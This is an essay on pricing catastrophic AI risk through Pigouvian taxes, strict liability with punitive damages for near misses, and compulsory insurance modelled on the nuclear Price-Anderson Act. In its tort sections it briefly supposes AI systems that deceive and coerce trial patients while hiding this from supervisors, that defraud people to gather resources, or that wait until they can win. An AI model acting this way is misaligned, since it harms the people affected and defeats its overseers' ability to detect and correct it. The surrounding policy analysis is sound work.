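# Pricing Catastrophic AI Risk Through Liability, Insurance and Taxes

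## Why catastrophic AI risk is an externality, and what a tax on it would look like

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system will do harm on a very large scale, for example by helping terrorists build a biological weapon or by escaping human control and killing everyone. A few companies, the developers, train or control the systems that might do this. The developer earns money from a system that works, and its customers get something they want, but most of the victims of a bad failure will be people who neither built the system nor bought it.

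Economists call such a cost a negative externality, meaning one that an activity imposes on people who take no part in its transactions. Exhaust fumes are the usual example. Unless a government steps in, the price of fuel does not include the harm that the fumes do to the driver's neighbours, so people drive more than they would if they had to pay for all the damage. The textbook remedy is to internalize the cost, which means making whoever creates a risk bear its expected cost, so that their interest matches society's. The expected cost is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability.

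Governments can make AI developers pay for the risk they impose on others in different ways. A Pigouvian tax, named after the English economist Arthur Pigou, charges the developer an amount equal to the expected external harm of its activity. Tort law, which lets people sue for harm other than breach of contract, makes the developer pay after someone has been harmed. A compulsory insurance rule makes the developer pay premiums to an insurer, which loses money if it underestimates the risk.

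### A worked example

In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor at Touro, described the developer's incentive as a bet. In his example, a company has a 50% chance of making $100 billion from a system and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world with it. The company's expected gain is $50 billion.

Comparing the expected harm with the company's expected gain requires a dollar value for a life. US regulatory agencies use about $10 million, which puts the value of eight billion lives at $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them all therefore has an expected cost to the world of $80 billion, which is $30 billion more than the company expects to gain. The company goes ahead anyway because it bears almost none of the $80 billion.

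The interviewer pointed out that the company's executives and shareholders would die too. Weil answered that their loss is orders of magnitude smaller than the world's. For example, if a life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of death is an expected loss of $10 per person, so ten directors together bear $100 of the expected harm.

Both figures are rough. The $80 billion leaves out everyone not yet born. The $50 billion leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay, and if that expected gain exceeded $30 billion, society might want the system after all. Defenders of AI development often point to wider benefits that developers cannot charge for. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, answered that governments should subsidise those benefits directly, because excusing developers from the cost of their risks is a poorly targeted subsidy.

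### The judgment-proof problem

The obvious way to charge for harm is to make the defendant pay damages afterward, but a defendant can lose only what it has, so damages don't deter harm beyond that limit. Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" when it can't pay the damages a court would award.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the standard economic analysis. An injurer chooses how much care to take, at a cost *x*. The probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as care rises, and an accident does harm *L*. Society would like the injurer to choose the level of care that minimises

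*x + p(x)L*.

Under strict liability, an injurer is liable for the harm it causes, however careful it was. If its assets *y* are smaller than *L* and it cares only about its average outcome, it minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. An injurer with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000.

Two errors result. First, the injurer takes up activities it should avoid. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. Second, the utility spends too little on safety once it has built the plant. This underspending is less severe under negligence, which holds defendants liable only if they are proven to have failed to take reasonable care, because a careful defendant owes nothing. But this also means that a careful defendant pays nothing for the risk that remains.

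A large enough AI disaster would cost more than even the largest developers could pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout (2025) considered the effect of a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Trout thought it could plausibly bankrupt Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, and several other startups, but was extremely unlikely to bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta, which had market values in the low trillions. Harms can be far larger than $20 billion, though. At $10 million a life, a developer worth $1.75 trillion could cover 175,000 deaths. A disaster that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, nearly six times the developer's value.

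Even 175,000 is a high estimate, because the company's shares would fall steeply after it killed so many people, and victims might have to compete with other creditors.

The gap is much wider in the worked example. Even if a court could still seize the company's whole $1.75 trillion after the end of the world, a one-in-a-million chance of losing that sum is an expected cost of only $1.75 million, and the company ought to face $80 billion. Once the harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse it gets, as Weil put it in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*.

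Trout doubts that this is the main problem with developers' incentives. Shavell's model counts only the assets a company has today and ignores the future profits it would lose in bankruptcy. Trout also suspects that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much the same if the law made them hold $20 billion in cash against an accident, and thinks the race for market share matters more. This seems right for a $20 billion accident at one of the largest companies, but the argument applies much less to harms in the trillions, which no developer could cover even with its future profits.

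An example in Shavell's paper suggests a way around developers' inability to pay for extinction. He imagines a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only about $100,000, because accidents are rare. Barring every operator with less than $2 million in assets would exclude some who could easily pay for the expected loss. Similarly, although nobody can pay $80 quadrillion for extinction, some developers can pay the expected loss of $80 billion, provided that somebody collects it beforehand.

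### What the ideal tax would do

A tax on expected harm would charge the developer in the example $80 billion before it went ahead with the project. The developer expects to gain only $50 billion, so it would drop the project.

The company could also make the system safer. If it halved the risk, to one in two million, the tax would fall by $40 billion, to $40 billion, which rewards precaution. The project would then have an expected profit of $10 billion before safety costs, so the company would proceed only if those costs were less than $10 billion, which is also what society should want.

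| Chance of killing everyone | Ideal tax | Expected gain after tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $8 billion | $42 billion |
| 1 in 2 million | $40 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 in 1.6 million | $50 billion | zero |
| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion | a loss of $30 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $800 billion | a loss of $750 billion |

At a risk above about one in 46,000, the tax on a developer worth $1.75 trillion would exceed the company's value and so amount to a ban.

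All of this depends on measuring the risk, and a government would be tempted to tax something it can count, such as the computing power used to train a model. Suppose it set the rate so that the company in the example still owed $80 billion. Halving the risk would then save the company nothing, because it could lower its bill only by training with less computing power. A careless developer would pay the same as a careful one that used the same amount.

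Weil, who used to advocate a carbon tax, thinks AI differs from climate change in two ways that favor lawsuits over taxes. First, the danger from AI is harder to measure. Every ton of carbon dioxide emitted at a given time does the same damage, whoever emits it, so economists can count the tons even if they disagree about how much each one costs. But two AI models of equal size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, depending on how they were built and tested. Second, harm from AI is easier to trace. A person harmed by an AI system can often identify the system and the company behind it, whereas nobody can tell whose emissions caused a particular flood.

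He also argued in the AXRP interview that if officials could assess a model's risk perfectly before its release, they could just decide whether to allow it. He conceded that a tax might still help, since officials would be unsure of the model's benefits. A tax on risk would also keep rewarding a company for reducing risk below the level needed for a permit, which a permit alone would not do.

### Trout's indemnity program

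*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) gives the most detailed design for such a charge, partly as an alternative to Weil's plan for damages after near misses. The government would indemnify developers, taking on their liability for disasters, and charge them for doing so.

Every developer that trains a model above a threshold of effective compute would have to join the program and pay a fee for each training run. Effective compute is the number of calculations used in training multiplied by a factor for algorithmic efficiency. To set the fees, a government agency would list possible disasters and estimate how bad each would be. At regular intervals, perhaps yearly, it would ask a large group of experts how likely each disaster was. For example, it might ask how likely an AI trained with a given amount of compute would be to cause a particular disaster within a given time. The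 scale of fees would stay fixed until the next survey. Developers would also have to answer the survey before they could train a new frontier model.

To encourage honest answers, Trout relies on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. The method pays for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 30% of respondents choose "one in a million" and the group had predicted 20%, that answer earns a bonus. People tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so someone who believes the answer is one in a million will expect it to be more popular than the group predicts, and will expect to earn the most by giving it. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that each person does best by answering honestly as long as they believe enough of the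 others are honest and nothing else tempts them to lie.

Developers also have an incentive to understate the risk, because a lower estimate means a lower fee. In the worked example, persuading the experts to lower their estimate from one in a million to one in two million would save $40 billion, and a bonus would have to be enormous to outweigh that. Trout's other remedy is to leave a developer's answer out of the calculation of its own fee. That removes the reason to understate the risk, but it leaves a reason to exaggerate, because the answer still affects what rivals pay. Trout would also fine collusion and fill most of the survey with independent experts. Relying mostly on independent experts is probably the most effective of these measures.

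The revenue would help pay for safety research. Each developer would rather let others fund this research because it is a public good that benefits them all. Trout proposes quadratic financing, a matching scheme in which the government adds up the square roots of all the contributions to a project and tops up its funding to the square of that sum. If four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million to bring the total to $16 million, whereas a single developer that gives $4 million gets no match. The matching money therefore goes to research that several companies find useful, although a company could also get it by posing as several contributors.

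The program's weak point is its fee. Trout recommends basing it on effective compute, so two developers who train at the same scale would pay the same even if one of them had halved the risk. Trout does want developers to lower their fees through safety work, and mentions individualized fees. But answers to a survey question about any AI "trained on compute x" cannot reflect one company's precautions. Those precautions would reduce its fee only after experts had noticed them and a later survey had lowered fees for all developers. Trout criticises the US nuclear indemnity program for the same problem, since its fees depended on a plant's maximum power output. Asking about each developer's models separately would help, though most of the experts would be judging systems they had never examined.

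Expert disagreement is a harder problem. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%, while other prominent researchers consider the danger overblown. Hinton's figure concerns AI in general, but if a single training run accounted for even a thousandth of the 10% risk, the ideal fee for that run would be $8 trillion. The truth serum can draw out what experts sincerely believe, but those beliefs may still be wrong. With opinions this far apart, using the average answer instead of the median could also change the fee by a large factor. Trout grants that both mechanisms need more empirical testing.

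Trout notes in a footnote that governments are also judgment-proof against extinction risks, since they could not pay out afterwards. The program could work as insurance for lesser disasters, where the state would survive to compensate the victims, but for extinction it is effectively a Pigouvian tax, and Trout also describes it as one. A tax can change behaviour without a payout because the fee itself is the deterrent, but the fee has to track the risk.

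### What economists' models find

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models this kind of disagreement. A single developer has an algorithm, and nobody knows how harmful it is. In the first period, the developer can sell it to everybody or test it on a limited number of users. In the second, it can expand or withdraw the algorithm, perhaps having learned more about the harm. The developer bears at most one household's share of the external harm, while society counts the harm to every household. The developer is also more optimistic than society, and nobody else can observe exactly what it believes.

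The three economists first consider a tax equal to the harm actually done. The tax works perfectly if the developer and society agree about the risk. If the developer is more optimistic than society, it expects a smaller bill and releases too much. In the worked example, a developer that puts the risk at one in ten million expects to owe $8 billion and goes ahead with the release.

A tax set in advance on the regulator's own estimate avoids that mistake, but an optimistic developer still underrates its own share of the harm and expects too much from what a trial will reveal, so it tries the algorithm on too many people. The regulator could correct for both errors by charging optimists more if it could identify them, but developers would feign pessimism to avoid the higher tax. (In Trout's scheme they would understate the risk, because their estimates feed into the fee.) Under the best policy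 in the model, the regulator caps the size of the trial instead of taxing it, and afterwards approves the algorithm or orders its withdrawal.

This result counts only against a simple tax on each licence sold. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax with sharp jumps could reproduce their optimal policy, and in the second period even the simple tax produces the right decision, by charging either nothing or the entire price. A more serious limitation is that the developer in their model can't make the algorithm safer and can only choose how many people use it. The model therefore leaves out the $40 billion reward for halving the risk, which is the best argument for a tax on risk.

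Their preferred policy also has difficulty with extinction, because it relies on being able to withdraw a harmful system. If a release is irreversible, a trial serves no purpose, and the regulator allows or forbids the algorithm based on what it already knows. The model does support taxing in advance when developers have limited means. This version of the model assumes that the developer and regulator hold the same beliefs and that taxes cannot exceed a period's sales revenue. A tax on realized harm then fails in both periods, while a tax in advance fails in the first but gets the second right. Testing and approval work in both periods.

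*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast an economy with many sectors should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous, when society learns about the danger over time. In the model, adoption should be gradual. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Firms that ignore part of the social damage adopt inefficiently. A uniform rule for all sectors helps but generally falls short of the best outcome, which sector-specific taxes can achieve. A flat tax on computing power has a similar defect, because it charges the same rate for uses that differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

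Other models support charging developers after harm occurs. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that in many scenarios, liability works better than restrictions imposed in advance. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that charges for realized harm work well when developers know much more about the risk than regulators do, the two sides mostly agree, and courts can enforce the damages. No court could enforce damages after extinction, so anyone who wants to price that risk through the courts has to charge for smaller accidents that courts would survive.

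## Weil's proposal: strict liability and punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposed charging developers after near misses, which are harms small enough to compensate but which could easily have been catastrophes. The developer would compensate the victims and also pay for the larger danger it had created.

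*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil's summary of the paper, identifies two gaps in US law. First, victims normally have to prove negligence, which means naming a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. This is hard when nobody knows how to make a powerful model reliably safe, and Weil says that not building the system doesn't count as a precaution. Second, some risks are uninsurable because the harm would be so large that no developer or insurer could pay for it, or no court would survive to award damages. Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI is plausibly of this kind.

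### Abnormally dangerous activities

Weil would apply strict liability so that victims don't have to prove negligence. Under this rule, as Weil noted in Noema, someone who loses a hand to a neighbour's pet tiger can collect damages however carefully the neighbour kept it. US courts already apply strict liability to a short list of "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and carry a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Training frontier models is uncommon because few companies can afford it, so the argument is mostly about the risk. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, also favors strict liability, because AI's creators admit that they don't know what their technology can do.

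Judges could add AI to the list without new legislation, but Weil doubts they will, because they would first have to accept that AI is as dangerous as he believes. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, add that courts rarely extend the list. Courts also tend not to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their control, which might protect a developer whose model others have downloaded.

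In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that Weil exaggerates the weakness of negligence law. Weil compares developers to drivers. After a crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. Ramakrishnan answers that society does not accept the release of a dangerous AI system in the way it accepts ordinary driving. He adds that a drug company can already be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer sued over a model's dangerous misbehaviour had argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers instead said they had taken reasonable care.

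Ramakrishnan's other objection rests on Shavell's point that companies facing bankruptcy take more care under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, or in a more profitable way that has a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion. Under strict liability it loses everything in either disaster, so it picks the more profitable release. This is a good argument against strict liability on its own, but Weil's punitive damages would penalize the more profitable release more heavily. After a near miss, the developer would owe the expected harm, which is $50 billion for that release and $10 billion for the other.

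### The punitive damages formula

Compensatory damages cover the harm a plaintiff suffered. Courts may add punitive damages to punish or deter. In an AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, Weil discussed the economic case for punitive damages, which comes from work by Polinsky and Shavell. If victims sue successfully in only one case in ten, the company pays for a tenth of the harm it does, and awarding ten times the harm in that one case corrects its incentives. Diamond (1997), in *Integrating Punishment and Efficiency Concerns in Punitive Damages for Reckless Disregard*, found that if the defendant had already accounted for all the social costs, any punitive damages would make matters worse. Weil therefore wants punitive damages only for harm that courts can't otherwise charge for.

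Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes the patients ill, and they sue. The system was misaligned, meaning it did not do what its deployers wanted, but it revealed this while the damage was still small. Perhaps its only goal was to finish one trial. Weil argues that the developer could not have been confident beforehand that the system would fail in such a limited way.

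Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for what each plaintiff should receive:

*S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)*

- *S* is the plaintiff's punitive damages.
- *N* is the total expected harm from the developer's conduct that no court could make it pay for.
- *CP* is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- *CT* is the total expected harm from the developer's conduct that a court could make it pay for.
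- *EP* is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, *EP* is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
- *EA* is the average elasticity across all the harms that a court could make the developer pay for.

For the company whose system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, *N* is $80 billion. Suppose the trial causes $100 million of compensable harm, $1 million of it to one patient, and the elasticities are equal. That patient's share is 1%, so the punitive award is $800 million. If every victim sues, the punitive awards total $80 billion.

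The elasticities change how the $80 billion is divided among plaintiffs, but not the total. Suppose half of the $100 million in harm came from deceiving patients, with an elasticity of 0.9, and half from an ordinary billing error, with an elasticity of 0.1. The average elasticity is 0.5, so a deceived patient with $1 million of harm would receive $1.44 billion, and someone who lost $1 million to the billing error would receive $160 million.

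An $800 million award for a $1 million injury is a windfall for the plaintiff. Weil's paper considers sending part of the money to an AI safety fund. Deterrence depends on how much the developer pays, regardless of who receives it.

To estimate *N*, Weil would have experts evaluate the model and list ways it might cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the model was capable of it and the chance that it would do it if capable, then multiply the two. For example, chances of 1% and one in 10,000 would give one in a million. Multiplying each product by the harm that catastrophe would cause and adding up the results gives a minimum for *N*, since the experts will have missed some possibilities. The estimate should reflect what a reasonable person would have thought when the developer trained or released the model, given what the developer knew or should have known.

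In almost every US state, damages for a death also exclude what life was worth to the person who died. Survivors can sue only for what they themselves lost. If courts applied this rule strictly, damages for a quick and painless human extinction would be zero. Weil doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would go that far, but he still wants legislatures to change the rule.

### Harm done or harm expected

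Weil is inconsistent about *CT*. He defines it as expected harm, but then writes that estimating it is a matter of how much harm the system "has actually done". His Lawfare article on tort law also uses the harm done. In its example, 100 trial patients suffer $100,000 of harm each, and the system had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. Weil divides the $2 billion expected cost of that risk equally among the patients, giving each $20 million.

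The difference matters whenever the near miss might not have happened. Suppose the $100 million accident had a 10% chance of happening. If *CT* is the harm done, the developer owes $80 billion after the accident and nothing otherwise, so it expects to pay $8 billion. If *CT* is the harm expected beforehand, *CT* is $10 million and each award is ten times as large. The developer then owes $800 billion after the accident and expects to pay the full $80 billion, as long as it can afford the award.

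| Chance of near miss | Bill if *CT* is harm done | Expected payment | Bill if *CT* is expected harm | Expected payment by a company worth $1.75 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 billion | $80 billion | $80 billion | $80 billion |
| 10% | $80 billion | $8 billion | $800 billion | $80 billion |
| 5% | $80 billion | $4 billion | $1.6 trillion | $80 billion |
| 1% | $80 billion | $0.8 billion | $8 trillion | $17.5 billion |

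*CT* is better read as expected harm. This reading makes the same correction that Polinsky and Shavell make for victims who don't sue, and Weil needs it for his claim that developers can't reduce their expected punitive damages just by having fewer small accidents. If the chance of a near miss falls from 10% to 5%, the damages for each near miss double, so the expected payment doesn't change. If *CT* were the harm done, the same change would save the developer $4 billion without reducing the risk of extinction.

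However, a developer may be unable to pay the award. Weil told Filan that liability policies cover at most about $10 billion, so nearly all of an $800 billion award would fall on the developer's own assets. In general, the award is *N* divided by the chance of a near miss. The developer can pay it only if a near miss is more likely than the catastrophe by a factor of at least the catastrophe's cost divided by the developer's wealth. For a company worth $1.75 trillion, that factor is about 46,000 for extinction and about six for a disaster that kills a million people and costs $10 trillion. Weil's plan is therefore much better suited to disasters that cost somewhat more than a developer can pay than to extinction.

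### Obstacles in court

The punitive awards would be 800 times the compensatory damages in the first calculation and 8,000 times when the near miss had a 10% chance. The Due Process Clause of the US Constitution limits such ratios, and Weil concedes that courts have been reluctant to approve high ones, though he says there are precedents for them. He thinks a statute would help because developers would know in advance what they might owe. That deals with the objection that the awards would be an unfair surprise, but the Supreme Court would still have to accept the ratio.

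Existing law also reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness. Weil would drop this requirement, since a careful developer can also impose a risk it doesn't pay for. Courts would be reluctant to do this, because they would have to change the rule for every kind of lawsuit, and because many judges see punitive damages as an expression of society's disapproval. They never took up Polinsky and Shavell's proposal, and Weil told Filan not to expect them to adopt his either, so he is relying on legislatures. Ramakrishnan thinks the present rule would apply to some developers, since one that defended a release by saying it couldn't reduce a known danger would risk punitive damages. Even where punitive damages are available, Weil knows of no precedent for basing their amount on a catastrophe that didn't happen.

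A jury would then have to estimate the size of the risk. Weil expects each side to bring its own experts. He argues that juries needn't be accurate as long as they aren't biased, because developers respond to the average award they expect. He also says that any policy to reduce AI risk depends on an estimate of that risk, and that a jury makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed.

Trout, who prefers a fee charged in advance, expects court estimates to be improvised and highly variable. Developers would then learn little from damages about which risks to reduce, and they might consider spending on good lawyers a safer investment than spending on safety. *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (Viscusi 1998) described punitive awards as highly variable and often impossible to predict, even for someone who knows the compensatory damages.

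Weil's point about averages fails when awards exceed what the developer can pay. Suppose the right award is $800 billion, but one jury in four would award $3.2 trillion and the rest nothing. The average award is correct, but a company worth $1.75 trillion would pay only about $440 billion on average. Trout is also right about lawyers. With $800 billion at stake, cutting the chance of losing by one percentage point saves an expected $8 billion, and a developer can hire most of its lawyers after the accident, whereas it has to pay for safety beforehand.

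### When near misses mislead or never come

A developer might also prevent the small accidents and leave the large risk untouched. Using expected harm for *CT* removes this incentive only while the developer can pay the growing damages. In the table, cutting the chance of a near miss from 5% to 1% reduces the expected payment from $80 billion to $17.5 billion. Weil acknowledges this danger and proposes giving heavy weight to elasticity, so that punitive damages apply to injuries whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely.

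Lawsuits against OpenAI suggest how hard that would be to judge. Ramakrishnan discusses several over suicides that a chatbot allegedly encouraged. The most obvious precaution, monitoring conversations for signs of distress, would probably do nothing to prevent extinction, so the elasticity seems close to zero. But the family in one case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, also alleges that the company compressed months of safety testing into a week, and longer testing might have caught other dangers. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. The elasticity therefore depends on which precaution the court considers, and Weil would choose the most cost-effective one.

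Another problem is that the formula uses only relative elasticity. If a system's only compensable harms were weakly linked to extinction, *EP* would equal *EA* and the formula would assign the entire $80 billion to those harms. The developer could then avoid the charge by preventing them, even though the risk of extinction had barely changed. Setting a minimum elasticity for punitive damages would prevent this, but the developer would then pay nothing for the risk of extinction.

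Developers could also avoid learning about the danger. Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages companies from testing their products and disclosing what they find, because the results become evidence against them. Weil's plan depends on such evidence to estimate *N*. He would judge developers by what they should have known as well as what they knew, but a jury will struggle to determine what a test that nobody ran would have shown.

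Some catastrophes may come without warning. Filan worried about very capable systems that either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that some would probably fail on the way, for example by defrauding people to gather resources before the developer shut them down. He added that near misses don't have to occur for the plan to work, because developers will take care if they expect to be sued after one. But he concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his plan would not work for risks unlikely to produce near misses. The most dangerous systems would be those that understood their situation well enough to wait until they could win, and they would also be the least likely to produce a lawsuit.

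### Races and disbelief

Liability makes each developer pay for its own risk, even in a race, but it doesn't cover the pressure that one developer puts on another. Weil imagines Meta publishing a model that helps Chinese companies catch up, which leads OpenAI to rush out a system that hurts someone. No court would hold Meta liable for that injury. Weil would consider addressing races through international agreements and antitrust exemptions that let companies coordinate. Strict liability in one country might also drive development abroad, so he suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments. None of this would do much if governments took over AI development, since they can often refuse to be sued and respond more to politics than to financial losses.

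Filan asked about developers who don't believe in the danger, and Weil agreed that liability alone might not worry Meta, where Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, dismissed the risk of extinction. Weil's remedy is compulsory insurance, which would give a more cautious insurer a say. But even a developer that dismisses extinction could fear punitive damages if it expects accidents and thinks juries will take the danger seriously. A developer that trusts its systems, though, will probably expect few accidents.

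### Hanson's foom liability

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had earlier proposed "foom liability", named after a slang term for an AI that rapidly improves itself. Hanson would also charge extra damages after smaller harms, but would set them by a fixed formula. A court would use a checklist of features associated with AI killing everyone, and multiply the award by a fixed factor for each feature present. With a factor of four, for example, three features would multiply the award by 64.

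Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries, and under his method nobody has to estimate a one-in-a-million probability. Weil told Filan that Hanson's formula was arbitrary and gave every feature equal weight. Many of the features are also matters of degree, such as whether a system is "sorta kinda self-improving", so juries would keep much of their discretion. Filan suggested, as a compromise, a simple rule that approximates Weil's formula. Weil liked the idea but didn't think anyone could write a good enough rule yet. If someone does, a legislature could require juries to use it, and developers and insurers could then estimate what they would owe much more easily.

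### Whether tort law should lead

Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should fill the gaps in AI regulation, and would choose regulation if they could have only one. They point to the judgment-proof problem, and note that victims may not be able to show which AI system harmed them. Courts also develop the law slowly, since cases take years and most settle before judgment.

Weil wants liability to play the central role. He would have legislatures announce the rules in advance, which deals with the delay. He also argues that regulators know less about the technology than developers do and have to decide earlier than a jury would. Regulators can require established safety practices, but they cannot easily make companies look for new ones. A developer that expects to pay for all the risk it creates has a reason to keep looking for new safety practices.

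By 2026 Ramakrishnan had become more critical of relying on liability alone, calling it "in certain respects perverse" because it gives developers an incentive to avoid gathering evidence. He wants the government or neutral experts to check that developers investigate their risks. Weil's plan needs a similar check, since juries can't estimate *N* without good evaluations of the model. The case for regulation is even stronger for extinction risks, because near misses would have to be far more common than the catastrophe for Weil's plan to work.

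The two sides disagree less about legislation. Weil accepts some regulation so long as the law states that the regulation doesn't displace lawsuits, and van der Merwe and colleagues want legislatures to be cautious about shielding developers from liability just because they followed the rules.

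## Mandatory insurance and the limits of what insurers can cover

Under a compulsory insurance rule, a developer could train or release a powerful model only if an insurer agreed to cover the harm it might do. The insurer would inspect the developer, set safety conditions and charge a premium based on the risk. Even a developer that dismissed the risk would have to satisfy a company that stood to lose money from it. The premium would act much like a Pigouvian tax, but it would price harm only up to the policy's limit.

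Weil would add such a rule to his plan for punitive damages. The required cover would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, so a developer whose model could help design a virus would need more than one whose model could not. Trout notes that Weil would also have the insurer pay only after the developer has used up its own assets. This limits moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear the loss. But the insurer of a company worth $1.75 trillion would then pay only if a disaster cost more than that, and $20 billion of cover would add about 1% to what victims could collect.

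Insurance also works only if courts hold developers liable, as Weil and Arnold (2025) argued in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of doing $1 billion of harm, but gaps in the law let victims recover only a tenth of their losses. The insurer would expect to pay $1 million instead of $10 million and would set its premium accordingly, even if the law required the developer to buy cover.

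### The nuclear precedent

Most proposals for compulsory AI insurance borrow from nuclear power. American utilities largely refused to build reactors until they could get affordable insurance, and in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to make it available. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the owner of a nuclear plant must now buy $500 million of private cover for each site, the most that insurers offer. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors taking part, that comes to as much as $15 billion. A 5% surcharge and the private cover could bring the total to about $16.3 billion.

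The industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress has committed itself only to consider further relief, and the Act names no source of money for it, although people often call the government the third layer of the system. Collecting the full $15 billion from reactor owners would take more than six years, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year.

No American nuclear accident has yet cost more than private insurance could cover. The worst, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in payments. The Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Price-Anderson Act would limit liability for a similar accident at three American reactors to $47.8 billion, which is why critics call the Act a subsidy.

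Nuclear insurers seem to have judged the risk well. American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that sells this liability cover, employs engineers who inspect plants and add surcharges for the riskier ones. Trout cites a 1981 study which calculated from the premiums that insurers expected one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government report at the time had estimated one in every 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer. However, because of the policy limit, they only had to judge how often reactors would fail, not how bad the worst failure could be. In 2025 the average site paid about $1.5 million, or 0.3%, for its $500 million of cover, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. After inflation, the pool offers little more cover than it did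 in 1957.

### Trout's nuclear model for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposed similar rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Lawmakers might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, or what the system harmed, such as a power grid.

The developer's liability would be strict, as in Weil's plan. It would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer and not, for example, a business that used the model. Insurers could then concentrate their limited capacity on a few developers. The law would require the developer to buy insurance and would cap its liability.

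Trout expects compulsory cover to help with both the judgment-proof problem and overconfidence. The developer most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger, and it will find a premium due now harder to ignore than a lawsuit it never expects to face. Insurers would also have reasons to fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules. In the nuclear industry, the utilities' safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, once got a company's chief executive dismissed by telling the company's board and the regulator about warnings that managers had ignored.

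In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) warns that strict liability could greatly increase what potential victims pay to insure themselves against injury. They would be worse off if the safety gain were worth less than the extra cost.

The cap is harder to defend. Trout argues that developers can't lose more than they own anyway, so a cap well above their wealth would cost victims little. But Trout also suggests that a cap much above $200 billion wouldn't make developers more careful. For a company worth $1.75 trillion, a $200 billion cap would remove almost 90% of what it stands to lose. A cap above the company's wealth would avoid this, but no insurer could cover it. Trout adds that a higher cap would mainly lead developers to do less, but society should want them to do less when a system's expected harm exceeds its benefits.

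### When insurers reduce risk

In a 2025 analysis, Trout examines when insurance makes accidents rarer and when it only spreads their cost. All insurance creates some moral hazard, so it reduces harm overall only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and safety research prevent more harm than the moral hazard causes. After finishing the analysis, Trout joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk and would gain from a larger market. AIUC did not fund the analysis.

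Insurance can do the most good where companies take too little care to begin with. Trout thinks AI developers do, because they are racing for market share, their rivals would benefit from their safety research, and an accident by any developer would damage the whole industry's reputation.

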